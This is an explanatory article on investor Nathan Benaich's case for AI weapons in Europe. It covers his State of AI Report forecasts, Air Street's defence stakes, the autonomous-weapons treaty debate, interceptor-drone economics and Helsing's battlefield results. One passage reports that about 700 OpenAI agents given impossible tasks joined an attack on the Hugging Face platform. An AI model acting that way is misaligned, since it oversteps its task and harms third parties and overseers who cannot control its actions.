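# Nathan Benaich on AI in defence and European defence technology

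## Benaich's defence writing and investments

Nathan Benaich is a venture capitalist and the editor of the State of AI Report, an annual survey of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has argued that Europe must build weapons that use AI, buy them from new companies and learn from Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. He also invests in companies that would gain if governments took this advice.

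Benaich has a biology degree from Williams College in the United States and a PhD in cancer research from Cambridge, and he has backed technology companies since 2013. He came to defence through AI, and the biographies in his own publications list no military service or job in the arms industry.

Benaich's venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, uses money from outside investors to buy minority stakes in young private companies. It profits if a few of them grow enough to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. According to a July 2026 reference page by Benaich in *State of AI Report*, the firm makes investments of $500,000 to $10 million each across the US and Europe, and defence is one of its sectors. The firm publishes a monthly newsletter and essays online as Air Street Press. Benaich wrote some of the defence pieces himself. Others use "we" and had contributions from colleagues, so they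 express the firm's views.

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck, usually published in October, that covers AI research, industry, politics and safety. Benaich started it in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, another investor. Hogarth left after the 2022 edition to run the British government's AI safety taskforce. Benaich has been the only named author since, though Air Street's staff help produce it.

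A few terms recur in this writing. A prime is a large, established arms maker that holds the main government contracts. Chatham House, the London think-tank, gives BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and Leonardo as examples, and notes that a handful of such firms came to dominate most defence markets after the Cold War. It uses "neo-primes" for the newer challengers, Helsing in Germany, Anduril in the US and the satellite company ICEYE in Finland. Procurement is how a defence ministry decides what to buy, tests it and signs contracts. Dual-use technology, such as camera drones and satellite images, has both civilian and military customers.

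### Military AI in the State of AI Report

In a retrospective for Air Street Press on the report's first five years, Benaich wrote that defence was "a taboo subject in much of the AI community" at the time of the early editions. Employees of large technology firms were then protesting against military work, and western governments were slow to see its importance.

By 2020 military AI had several slides to itself. Hogarth and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, wrote in their summary that the US military was "absorbing AI progress from academia and industry labs". They cited a US Army Research Lab paper, published three months after DeepMind's breakthrough at the strategy game StarCraft II, that used the same game to study whether commands in ordinary language could help a program learn when rewards are rare. They also listed a five-year, $800 million order to the contractor Booz Allen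 Hamilton and $75 million to Lockheed Martin for a jamming pod that uses machine learning. In a virtual dogfighting tournament run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program from Heron Systems beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. Hogarth and Benaich cautioned that the degree of real-world impact was "not yet clear". Nearly everything on these slides was American, and European defence start-ups appeared in the 2020 report only in a forecast.

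A year later, the caution was gone. "AI is now literally an arms race", wrote Hogarth and Benaich (2021) in *State of AI Report*, because armies had deployed autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) on the battlefield. The web summary of the same edition (State of AI Report, 2021) refers only to "reports" of recent use. It explains that AI researchers had until then thought of the arms race as a figure of speech for competition between programs in a laboratory. The deck also included a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. Of these, 73% opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, and as a group they did not trust their own governments' militaries. Benaich's later essays on defence are partly addressed to such researchers.

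After the invasion of Ukraine, Hogarth and Benaich (2022) noted in *State of AI Report* that defence AI start-ups were receiving still more funding, and the 2023 edition covered record investment in American ones. Air Street Press (2023), in the launch essay for that edition, called the war "a laboratory for AI warfare" and praised what soldiers could do by cleverly combining "relatively improvised systems". Benaich's retrospective adds that governments are the only legitimate customers for these products and that the new companies had run into long-standing buying procedures, a problem that would occupy him from then on.

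The 2024 report examined how American start-ups had fared in Ukraine. According to a follow-up from Air Street Press, the companies were eager to help, but their products sometimes disappointed at the front. The follow-up also discusses other defence themes from the report, including the difficulties of government contracting and the need for investors to invest before companies have contracts.

Defence was no longer a main story in the next edition. Benaich's (2025) launch page for *State of AI Report 2025* presents nine main stories, none of them about weapons. The closest, on AI as an instrument of national strategy, concerns the American export of chips, models and standards as a single package.

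In his launch essay for *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) discusses the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted access for any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Benaich also reports that a group in northern Yemen ran several copies of Anthropic's model Claude as a software team to write guidance code for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic found no sign of a working weapon in the field.

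The part of that essay most relevant to Europe concerns access to AI models rather than weapons. In June 2026 an American export directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended both for every user until the start of July. Benaich concludes that Washington can withdraw a critical technology at once, and that Europe needs enough capability of its own to keep essential work running through a cutoff. He does not mention European arms companies, although he had invested in several by then. Despite the conflict of interest, the report's headline stories have not promoted those holdings.

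### Two forecasts and their grades

Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which its authors grade as hit, partial or miss in the following edition. Only one of the 78 forecasts published since 2018 concerns defence companies. In October 2020 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that "a wave of Chinese and European defense-focused AI startups" would respond to Pentagon investment in American firms and "collectively raise over $100M in the next 12 months". They marked it a miss in 2021, writing, "Funding did not reach this level, yet."

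In June 2026 a single European company, the Berlin drone maker STARK, raised €500 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Stark Defence raises €500M led by Sequoia and Founders Fund*. Hogarth and Benaich were right about the direction, but their twelve-month deadline was too short. State of AI Report (2026) audited the forecasts and found the same problem with the deadline in many of the misses. It accepts that a one-year forecast should count as a miss if it comes true late.

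The other forecast, from the 2025 edition, was that a "deepfake/agent-driven cyber attack" would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades it partial because AI risks did reach the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, but nobody could establish that an attack had set off an emergency debate. It advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", and this one looks generous. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* had defined a hit as an urgent session in response to a specific attack, and said that a scheduled debate "does not clear the bar". By that standard the prediction missed. The Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025, a few weeks before Benaich published the forecast.

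Of the 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, a score of 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partials. Geopolitical forecasts did worse, scoring 38% with half credit in the audit, tied with investment for the lowest of any category. However, that score is based on only four forecasts, from the 2018 to 2024 editions. Adding the three geopolitical forecasts graded in 2026 (a hit, a partial and a miss) raises the score to 43% across seven forecasts. The defence funding forecast is one of the three misses among those seven. The NATO forecast is classed under safety, so it does not affect the score.

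Few investors keep a scorecard like this, and it is a real discipline, but seven forecasts are too few to say much about anyone's judgement. A more notable limitation is that the scorecard omits Benaich's case for European defence. He began making that case publicly in 2023, but no forecast in that year's edition or any later one attaches a date or a number to European rearmament, procurement reform or a weapon's performance.

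### The essays

Benaich began making his case on defence publicly in May 2023 with an op-ed in the Financial Times. The Air Street Press archive lists a post from about the same time titled "European governments need to start taking defence innovation seriously". "Why we believe in defense", published in October 2023 just after that year's report, argues that technology investors have a responsibility to fund the sector. A study of defence procurement followed late in the year.

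Benaich also sat on a panel at a symposium on AI and national security, with academics and people from the intelligence community. The panel discussed the difficulty of turning research into something a security service can use and the barriers that keep start-ups out. Benaich later published his notes through Air Street Press, with the defence slides from the 2023 report attached.

The 2024 follow-up on the report's defence slides resulted from a summit in Madrid, where one of Benaich's colleagues chaired a panel with the head of the drone software company Auterion and a partner at Accel, a venture firm that had invested in Helsing. Air Street then made a submission to the Strategic Defence Review, the British government's plan for its armed forces, published in June 2025. By October 2026 Benaich had extended the argument from weapons to AI models in an essay called "Europe cannot rent its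 way to AI sovereignty", which says that having a data centre on its soil gives a country no control over the models inside it. Air Street wants finance, politics and culture to reward people for building mission-driven companies in Europe, and calls this European Dynamism.

### Air Street's stakes in defence companies

Air Street made its first defence investment in 2021, when it backed Modern Intelligence. This was before the invasion of Ukraine and two years before the op-ed. Its second was in Lambda Automata, a Greek company that makes autonomous surveillance towers. Air Street Press (2023) announced the investment in its November newsletter. Lambda Automata later renamed itself Delian Alliance Industries, and Air Street invested in it again in 2025. Air Street has also backed Polar Mist.

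The largest deal Air Street has led came in June 2026, when the French company Alta Ares raised €50 million for interceptors, drones that use AI to find and destroy other drones. Dina (2026) reports in *Alta Ares raises €50M for AI drone interceptors* that they have already brought down Russian drones over Ukraine, and that the company aims to make each interception cost less than the drone it destroys. A lead investor negotiates the terms of a round but need not supply most of the money. If Air Street kept to its stated ceiling of $10 million, other investors supplied more than four-fifths of the total.

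Air Street has not been confirmed as an investor in STARK, which builds strike drones (uncrewed aircraft that destroy a target by flying into it). Two American firms, Sequoia and Founders Fund, led STARK's €500 million round in June 2026, which valued the two-year-old company at more than €3.5 billion.

Benaich has a direct financial interest in what his essays recommend. They urge ministries to buy more from defence start-ups like those Air Street invests in, and these companies' revenue depends on what ministries buy. If ministries buy more, Air Street's stakes in them rise in value, and a general partner in a venture fund normally takes part of the profit. Contracts matter all the more because takeovers, the other way to make a profit, are likely to be few. At the Madrid summit, the Accel partner Jonathan Turner did not expect many takeovers of young defence companies soon, since governments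 are wary of foreign buyers and most European countries have few domestic ones. The sums are also large for Air Street, since one investment at the $10 million ceiling would use about a twelfth of the $121 million second fund it announced in 2023.

Benaich was interested in European defence start-ups before he is known to have owned shares in any, which makes it somewhat less likely that owning shares led him to his opinion. The conflicts-of-interest page in the 2020 deck lists eight companies in which he and Air Street held shares, none of which makes weapons. The page covers only companies that the deck cites, so it does not prove that he held no shares in a weapons maker, but it is consistent with this order of events. Since investing in defence start-ups, he has had an incentive to keep his opinion and to choose evidence that supports it.

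Benaich does not hide his holdings, but some pieces disclose more than others. The November 2023 newsletter was very open, announcing the Lambda Automata stake and the essay on why investors should fund defence in a single sentence. The 2024 follow-up disclosed less. It calls procurement "broken", criticises the way primes can favour dividends and share buybacks over research, and discusses Anduril, Saronic, Helsing and Auterion by name, but does not mention that Air Street had been investing in defence start-ups since 2021. In the 2026 launch essay, Benaich names his investments when he writes about robots and protein design. The July 2026 reference page describes the State of AI Report as independent and states that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. It lists defence among the sectors in which the publisher invests, but does not name the companies.

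## The case for arming Europe with AI, and the case against

Benaich has made his case for AI weapons piecemeal since 2023, in essays, investment announcements and a conference talk. Reduced to its steps, the argument is this:

1. Democracies have a right to defend themselves, and today that takes weapons that use AI.
2. Hostile states will deploy autonomous weapons whatever the West does.
3. Europe can no longer assume that the United States will protect it.
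4. So Europeans who refuse to build such weapons do not prevent them. They only leave other people to decide how armies use them.

Air Street invoked the right to self-defence in *Our investment in Lambda Automata, the defense tech ecosystem*, an essay published on Air Street Press in October 2023, just after Hamas attacked Israel. The firm wrote that money, equipment and technology had sustained Ukraine, not western expressions of solidarity. It concluded that investors can either back founders who build "robust, ethical technology" or leave the decisions to people "who don't share our values or our squeamishness".

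People who don't run venture funds also make the moral case for rearming. In February 2026 the heads of the German and British armed forces, General Carsten Breuer and Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, wrote in a joint letter that "rearmament is not warmongering", as Burke (2026) reports in *German and UK military chiefs state case for rearming*. However, the case for rearming does not by itself justify autonomous weapons.

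For that, Benaich relies largely on Dimitrios Kottas, the founder of Delian Alliance Industries, one of Air Street's investments. The two men spoke with Adam Satariano of the New York Times at an AI conference in June 2025, and Benaich (2025) wrote up the conversation in *What comes after the peace dividend*. Kottas said that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that "revisionist powers" were already deploying lethal autonomous systems at scale without moral reservations. He called it "a dead-end debate" to argue about the ethics of putting a missile on a drone while an adversary mass-produces them. The write-up's example is the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where new technology destroyed conventional forces. That war is good evidence that drones can beat tanks, but an armed drone with a remote pilot does not choose its own targets. Benaich says in the same piece that remote control still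 dominates.

His own conclusion is blunter than Kottas's: "The most unethical path is inaction."

### How the weapons work, and where people control them

One of the three technical abilities Kottas and Benaich want is sensor fusion. A modern battlefield is full of cameras, radars, drones and phones, each of which captures part of the scene. Fusion software aligns their readings in time and location, identifies which readings come from the same object, and continually estimates what the object is and where it is going. The software can then pass the target to an "effector", the military term for anything that acts on a target, such as a missile or a jammer. Kottas calls this "any sensor to any effector". In Air Street Press' *Defense AI company Delian Alliance Industries raises a $14M Series A*, Benaich compares the result to Iron Dome, Israel's missile shield, and calls it an "AI-powered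 kill chain". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Another is navigation without satellites. Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out and a "spoofer" can replace them with false ones. A drone with a camera can instead match the terrain below against stored images. The open sea has few landmarks, and Benaich lists navigation there among the unsolved problems.

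The last is the ability to carry on when communications fail. A remotely piloted drone is useless once an enemy jams its radio link. If the drone carries software that can recognise a target, it can finish the mission alone.

Benaich's account is in tension over whether a weapon should need human permission to attack. Summarising Kottas, he writes that a weapon without "persistent links" to its operators must still find its way, spot targets and "ask for permission to engage". A few lines later he adds, in his own voice, that "militaries want Level 5 autonomy", the car industry's term for a vehicle that never needs a human driver. If jamming has cut the link when a weapon requests permission, it can hold fire, wait for a brief connection or attack without an answer. A weapon without "persistent" links could still get permission during a brief connection, but Level 5, taken literally, means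 it never needs permission.

In the 2023 essay, the 2025 conversation, the Delian announcement and his 2026 letter from Munich, Benaich does not say where a person must stay in control of a weapon, and the phrase "ethical technology" does not rule out anything specific. He is more demanding about software. In his letter introducing the 2026 State of AI Report, he describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks. He concludes that "a poorly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task" and that oversight must follow what agents actually do. He does not apply this lesson to weapons, although nobody can oversee a strike drone in this way when it is out of radio contact.

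A commander can keep some control over a weapon without a radio link by setting limits before launch on where it may search, for how long, and what kinds of object it may hit. Rules like these are much of what Benaich's opponents are asking for.

### The campaign for binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects that the user of an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Machine learning makes this worse by making the software's behaviour harder to predict.

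In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. It acknowledges that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervisor. It worries that armies are loosening those constraints.

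Much of what Air Street invests in could remain legal under these rules. An interceptor that hunts other drones would be restricted but not banned, because it attacks an object, whereas a drone that selects soldiers as targets by itself would be illegal. Benaich tells sceptics that "pacifism isn't a strategy", but the ICRC does not argue for pacifism.

The ICRC also disputes the claim that new weapons will be more precise and humane, pointing to widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the destruction may result more from how commanders choose to fight than from autonomy. The argument that autonomous weapons are unpredictable is stronger, because it applies even to an army that wants to obey the law.

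Stop Killer Robots, which published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* after the latest UN talks, campaigns for a treaty that would guarantee human control over the use of force. It also objects to what it calls digital dehumanisation, arguing that a machine that selects people as targets reduces them to data, even if it never makes a mistake. The campaign wants technology workers to resist the weaponisation of AI. Benaich is trying to recruit the same people, and tells founders that this is their "Manhattan Project moment".

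### Would restraint change what adversaries do?

Much of the disagreement is about how rivals would respond. European restraint would harm only Europe if Russia will deploy autonomous weapons regardless, but if rivals build them partly because the West does, arming Europe would increase the danger it is meant to counter. Each side would also have reason to remove its operators from decisions once the other had gained speed by doing so. Benaich assumes that rivals will not hold back and offers little evidence beyond what Kottas says.

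The ICRC's best counterexample, the treaty protocol that banned blinding laser weapons, proves that states can give up a weapon before its use becomes widespread. But blinding lasers were easier to give up than a technology that keeps drones flying through jamming, which both armies in Ukraine need now.

A more direct test came in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that includes the laser protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Seven of those states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year.

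In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives a partisan but detailed account of how the text shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for binding rules.

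Russia's conduct in Geneva supports Benaich's pessimism, because a government that refuses even to negotiate rules binding everyone is unlikely to follow a European example of restraint. But Løvold describes the United States as weakening the text alongside Russia, so the "revisionist powers" Kottas has in mind are not the only obstacle. Benaich's argument also works only against one-sided limits, and the treaty's supporters were proposing mutual ones. A European government can both buy interceptors and vote for such a treaty. The choice would be harder if the majority wrote a treaty without Russia, because that treaty would bind only the states that joined.

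The US and China gave a hint of mutual restraint. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording is also narrow. He said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, and a general who ordered a thousand drones to find their own targets would meet that condition. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, set a stricter standard at the UN Security Council on November 24. According to the ICRC (2026), she argued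 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

Restraint also has a downside within the western alliance. The German Marshall Fund (2026) observes that the United States, Israel and Ukraine use AI for targeting, while America's European allies have generally been more cautious. It warns that their systems will be hard to use together without at least a shared baseline.

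### Who decides: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Chatham House warned of distrust and of a powerful tech-military complex, in which technology companies and armed forces come to depend on each other. Benaich tells investors that the reward is "not just" financial, because "You're backing freedom", an appeal that shows how easily patriotic and commercial motives merge.

He would presumably reply, as in the 2023 essay, that people with scruples gain influence over weapons by taking part. Anthropic's experience tests that claim. The company won a $200 million Pentagon contract in 2025 and kept its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In his April newsletter, *State of AI*, Benaich (2026) recounts what followed. In late February a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, publicly attacked the restrictions. On February 27 the White House ordered every federal agency to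 phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal court barred further punishment while the case proceeded.

In August, a California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

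So taking part gave Anthropic a say only until the customer objected. OpenAI quickly stepped in, which fits Benaich's view that somebody else will always do the work. But OpenAI's contract reportedly had "red lines" against the same two uses (Benaich writes "allegedly"), so Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a norm. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted reports in April that American forces were still using Anthropic's model, Claude, in operations despite the dispute.

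The 2026 State of AI Report treats the affair as a struggle over authority. In his letter, Benaich places it under the theme of Washington asserting control over frontier AI and concludes that developers and governments "are contesting who sets the boundaries". He does not say whether Anthropic set the right limit on autonomous weapons.

### Europe's dependence on the United States

The export directive of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, gave Benaich a new argument for European capability. American officials had acted four days after the release of the model Fable, on a disputed claim that users could get around its safeguards against hacking. A week after the order, Benaich wrote *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* for Air Street Press, in which he compares Europe to a tenant whose landlord can lock the door. He writes that a hospital, a bank or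 "a defence ministry planning for a conflict" may run on an American system, and that Chinese open models would replace one dependency with "a thornier one".

He does not think Europe can match American spending. "The goal is not parity, it is leverage", he writes, by which he means a European model good enough to make a cutoff survivable. He wants governments to be early and demanding customers for such models, and companies to own the models that matter most to them.

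A European model would still need chips. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (2025), Benaich dismissed a $20 billion project in the United Arab Emirates as sovereign in name only because it relied entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. The same objection applies to a European model trained on Nvidia hardware. However, chips already in a data centre keep running after an export ban, while a rented model can stop the same day. Owning the model therefore gives Europe more time, which is valuable in a war, but does not make it independent. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has likewise argued in Tech Policy Press that Europe's dependence goes beyond access to the best models.

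Europe's military dependence on America is older, and the evidence for it has grown since Benaich published *A letter from the Munich Security Conference* (2026) on Air Street Press. In it he recalled Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that American support was conditional, and judged that Secretary of State Marco Rubio's softer speech a year later had changed only the tone. In June 2026 Washington listed forces it would withdraw from NATO's pool, including a third of its assigned fighters and nearly half its maritime patrol aircraft, according to Großwald's *The eyes got cheap, the shots didn't* (2026). Defense Priorities, an American think-tank, expects the uncertainty to outlast Trump.

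Benaich also points out that allies put themselves first in wartime, as Israel did when it redirected arms production to its own needs after October 2023. Europe faces this risk in air defence. CSIS's *Europe Needs an ASAP Program for Air Defense* says that Lockheed makes only 96 interceptors a year for THAAD, an American missile-defence system, and that restocking American arsenals will come before deliveries to Europe. Benaich concedes that European factories would face the same competing demands if several European states were at war at once, so a country that bought European but had no production line of its own could still have to wait.

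Those who favour buying American reply that Europe needs weapons now. *Barometer Check*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, urged Europeans in February 2026 to move quickly on air defence, electronic warfare and reconnaissance, "often – but not always" in partnership with American industry. It expected an American missile battalion to arrive in Germany later that year and give Europe time to develop its own long-range missiles. By July, according to Großwald's *Grading the promise*, Germany was instead preparing to buy one of the weapons the battalion was to have brought, and had requested up to 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The purchase still needed American export approval. Germany's decision shows how little Europe can yet offer in place of such missiles and how risky it is to plan around American promises.

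Benaich's own letter supports the case for conventional forces, because it describes shortages of tanks and artillery rather than of AI. He quotes a complaint that the British army will have 148 modern tanks by 2030 and has replaced 19 howitzers given to Ukraine with just 14 guns, while Poland will soon have 980 tanks and 685 self-propelled guns. According to the Reuters report that Großwald cites, the American withdrawal left gaps in aircraft and warships, and by July European members had filled all of them except strategic bombers.

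European governments may not have the money for both autonomous systems and conventional forces. Benaich reports that support for higher defence spending falls from 40% to 28% in France and from 37% to 24% in Germany. At the start of the letter he says the drop occurs when voters are asked about higher taxes or welfare cuts, but later he describes it as a change over the past year. Either way, only about a quarter of voters in the two countries accept the cost, so autonomous systems have to compete for money with shells, tanks and soldiers' pay.

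## What Ukraine shows about AI weapons and the companies that make them

Benaich's answer to tight budgets is that the new weapons are cheap. *STARK raises €500M to build Europe's next defense prime*, published by Air Street Press, says that a tank costs several million dollars while the drone that destroys it can cost a few thousand. The article discloses that Air Street has invested in STARK. Benaich calls this exchange of cheap drones for expensive tanks "the most consequential lesson of the war in Ukraine", and expects the next war to be won by whoever can build cheap uncrewed systems faster than the enemy destroys them.

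He applies the same reasoning to air defence in Air Street Press' *Alta Ares*, an essay on Air Street's investment in the company. He warns that a defender who fires a million-dollar missile at a cheap drone "may win the intercept and still lose the campaign". Hadrien Canter, who runs Alta Ares, told Benaich's 2026 conference that "the quantity is the quality", according to Air Street Press' *Europe's air defense gap*.

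STARK's drones cost more than Benaich's comparison implies. DroneXL (2026) reports that Germany's first order, in February 2026, was worth about €269 million for several thousand drones. Even if "several thousand" meant 9,000, each would cost about €30,000, though the price may include training and support. That is several times what Benaich implies, but still far less than the price of a tank.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

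The Shahed, an Iranian-designed strike drone that Russia now also builds, can carry a 50-kilogram warhead more than 1,000 kilometres. According to a CSIS estimate in Air Force Times (2026), each costs Russia as little as $35,000, while a missile for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, and President Zelensky puts their average success rate above 60%.

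If Russia launches 100 Shaheds at a cost of $3.5 million, firing one Patriot missile at each would cost Ukraine $300 million. Suppose Ukrainian crews instead use $5,000 interceptor drones that hit 60% of the time, and have time for three attempts at each Shahed. The first 100 drones would destroy 60 Shaheds, the next 40 would destroy 24, and a further 16 would destroy nine or ten. Ukraine would spend $780,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the attack, and about six Shaheds would get through.

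Canter says that even the best systems stop only 25% to 75% of targets. At 25%, three attempts would still cost less than $1.2 million, but 42 Shaheds would get through. The lower hit rate raises the cost by about half and lets through more than six times as many Shaheds. The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent, but cloud or jamming can make every attempt fail.

The price of a Shahed is also uncertain. A Ukrainian official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026) puts it at up to $50,000, while UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts it at more than $100,000. Even at $100,000 per Shahed, a Patriot missile costs about 30 times as much as its target.

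A price ratio also leaves out the value of what the Shahed would have hit. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* raises this objection to headlines about American warships firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones in the Red Sea, and *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO air-power centre JAPCC, argues that analysts should count the value saved. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) notes that one strike drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. Stopping that drone would have been well worth a $3 million missile. But this reasoning could justify almost any intercept, since most things worth defending cost more than a missile. A speaker interviewed by Breaking Defense (2026) accepted the principle but warned that nobody could use it to "hand wave away the cost problem".

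The limited stock of air defence missiles is a better argument for cheap interceptor drones than the missiles' price. In RUSI's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready to fight* (2026), the analyst Justin Bronk estimates that Russia makes 6,000 to 7,000 strike drones a month, enough to exhaust NATO's high-value air defence missiles within weeks. A Patriot missile fired at a Shahed is unavailable when a ballistic missile arrives, which no small drone can stop. UNITED24 Media describes interceptor drones as a way to preserve missile systems rather than replace them.

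Interceptor drones already accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February 2026, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief. An air force colonel quoted in C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets* put their share at 30% for the country as a whole.

The advantage may not last. Early in 2026 Russia was testing jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 km/h, according to an Economist report relayed by DroneXL. The P1-SUN, a leading Ukrainian interceptor, reaches about 350 km/h. Canter says some Shaheds now carry rear-facing sensors and swerve when an interceptor approaches. Ukraine's interceptors are also vulnerable to decisions by an American company. By October 2026 SpaceX had stopped its Starlink satellite terminals from working above about 160 km/h, and Zelensky said this effectively blocked fast interceptors, according to the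 Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026).

### Buying at the speed of the front

A cheap weapon is of little use if the enemy has learned to jam it before the army buys it. Air Street Press estimated that equipment at the front stays useful for about six months because electronic warfare changes so quickly. At the Madrid summit in October 2024, Alex Bornyakov of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said that contracting took 21 days, compared with two or three years before the war.

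Certification took three to four months on top of the 21 days. If testing comes before the contract, a new design is four or five months old by the time the army orders it. A supplier therefore has to keep changing the product after approval, and Canter's engineers test in combat every week or two.

Air Street's other figures from 2024 show why western companies struggled. Ukraine could not afford Anduril's Altius 600 drone, for which Taiwan was being charged close to $1 million each, or the Switchblade 600, which cost more than $100,000 from an established American contractor. Foreigners had invested only $9 million in Ukrainian defence start-ups in a year, because Russia could bomb the factories, foreign investors could not get wartime insurance and capital controls made it hard to move money out.

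The point about American drones is the most out of date. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet strike drones in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал, so at least one American design now reaches the front in large numbers. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* reports that Anduril had trouble with jamming in Ukraine but later recovered with the Altius. Foreign companies, including STARK, now also invest in production in Ukraine, though building their own factories is different from backing Ukrainian founders. The figures of 21 days and six months date from 2024, and the buying speed comes from an official describing his own government.

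### Helsing and Auterion

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021, when most venture capitalists still avoided European defence. The Spotify founder Daniel Ek backed it early through his fund, and by June 2025 American investors valued it at about €12 billion, according to Kyiv Post. In July 2026 it raised another $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, the highest of any European defence start-up, according to *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Much of the money came from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund, although Helsing sells itself to European governments as a route to independence.

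In 2024 Air Street could say only that Helsing seemed to be working with Ukrainian manufacturers, and that its work was "shrouded in a degree of mystery (potentially on purpose)". Much more has become public since then, a good deal of it through leaks.

The work with Ukrainian manufacturers produced the HF-1, a plywood strike drone, and Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply 4,000 of them. The following year a Ukrainian soldier, Oleksandr Karpiuk, complained that the HF-1 cost €16,700 when a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Helsing's partner Terminal Autonomy had advertised it without Helsing's software for up to €1,800, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*. Helsing denied that the price was so high but would not give the actual price. If Karpiuk was right, almost nine-tenths of the price was for something other than the basic drone. The head of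 a Kyiv drone laboratory told Bloomberg that the software had problems but worked really well, and could hit targets up to 75 kilometres away. But Ukraine still had about 40% of the delivered HF-1s in storage in November 2025, according to a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw.

By then, Helsing was switching the contract to the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone that takes off from a catapult and can fly up to 100 kilometres. In early 2025 it had announced an order for 6,000 of the drones. The HX-2's software can pick out a target, and once the pilot confirms it, the drone flies the rest of the way on its own.

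Early results at the front were poor. Only 25% of the HX-2s launched in tests by one Ukrainian regiment, according to the same presentation, and the drones lacked components needed for AI guidance and target-finding. Helsing disputed the launch failures, and the ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. A Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper WELT recorded five hits in 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The document attributed the failures more to unstable video and weak target acquisition than to Russian air defences. People who spoke to Bloomberg also described jamming that cut the link to the operator, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

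The HX-2 hardly ever failed on test ranges. All 17 of its flights in German trials in October 2025 succeeded, and Helsing (2026) claims hit rates at or near 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Small samples do not explain why it did worse at the front, because five hits in 14 there are compatible with a true rate of roughly 16% to 61%, while 17 successes in 17 trial flights point to a rate above 80%. Something about the front, whether jamming, weather, tired crews or faulty equipment, made the drone perform much worse.

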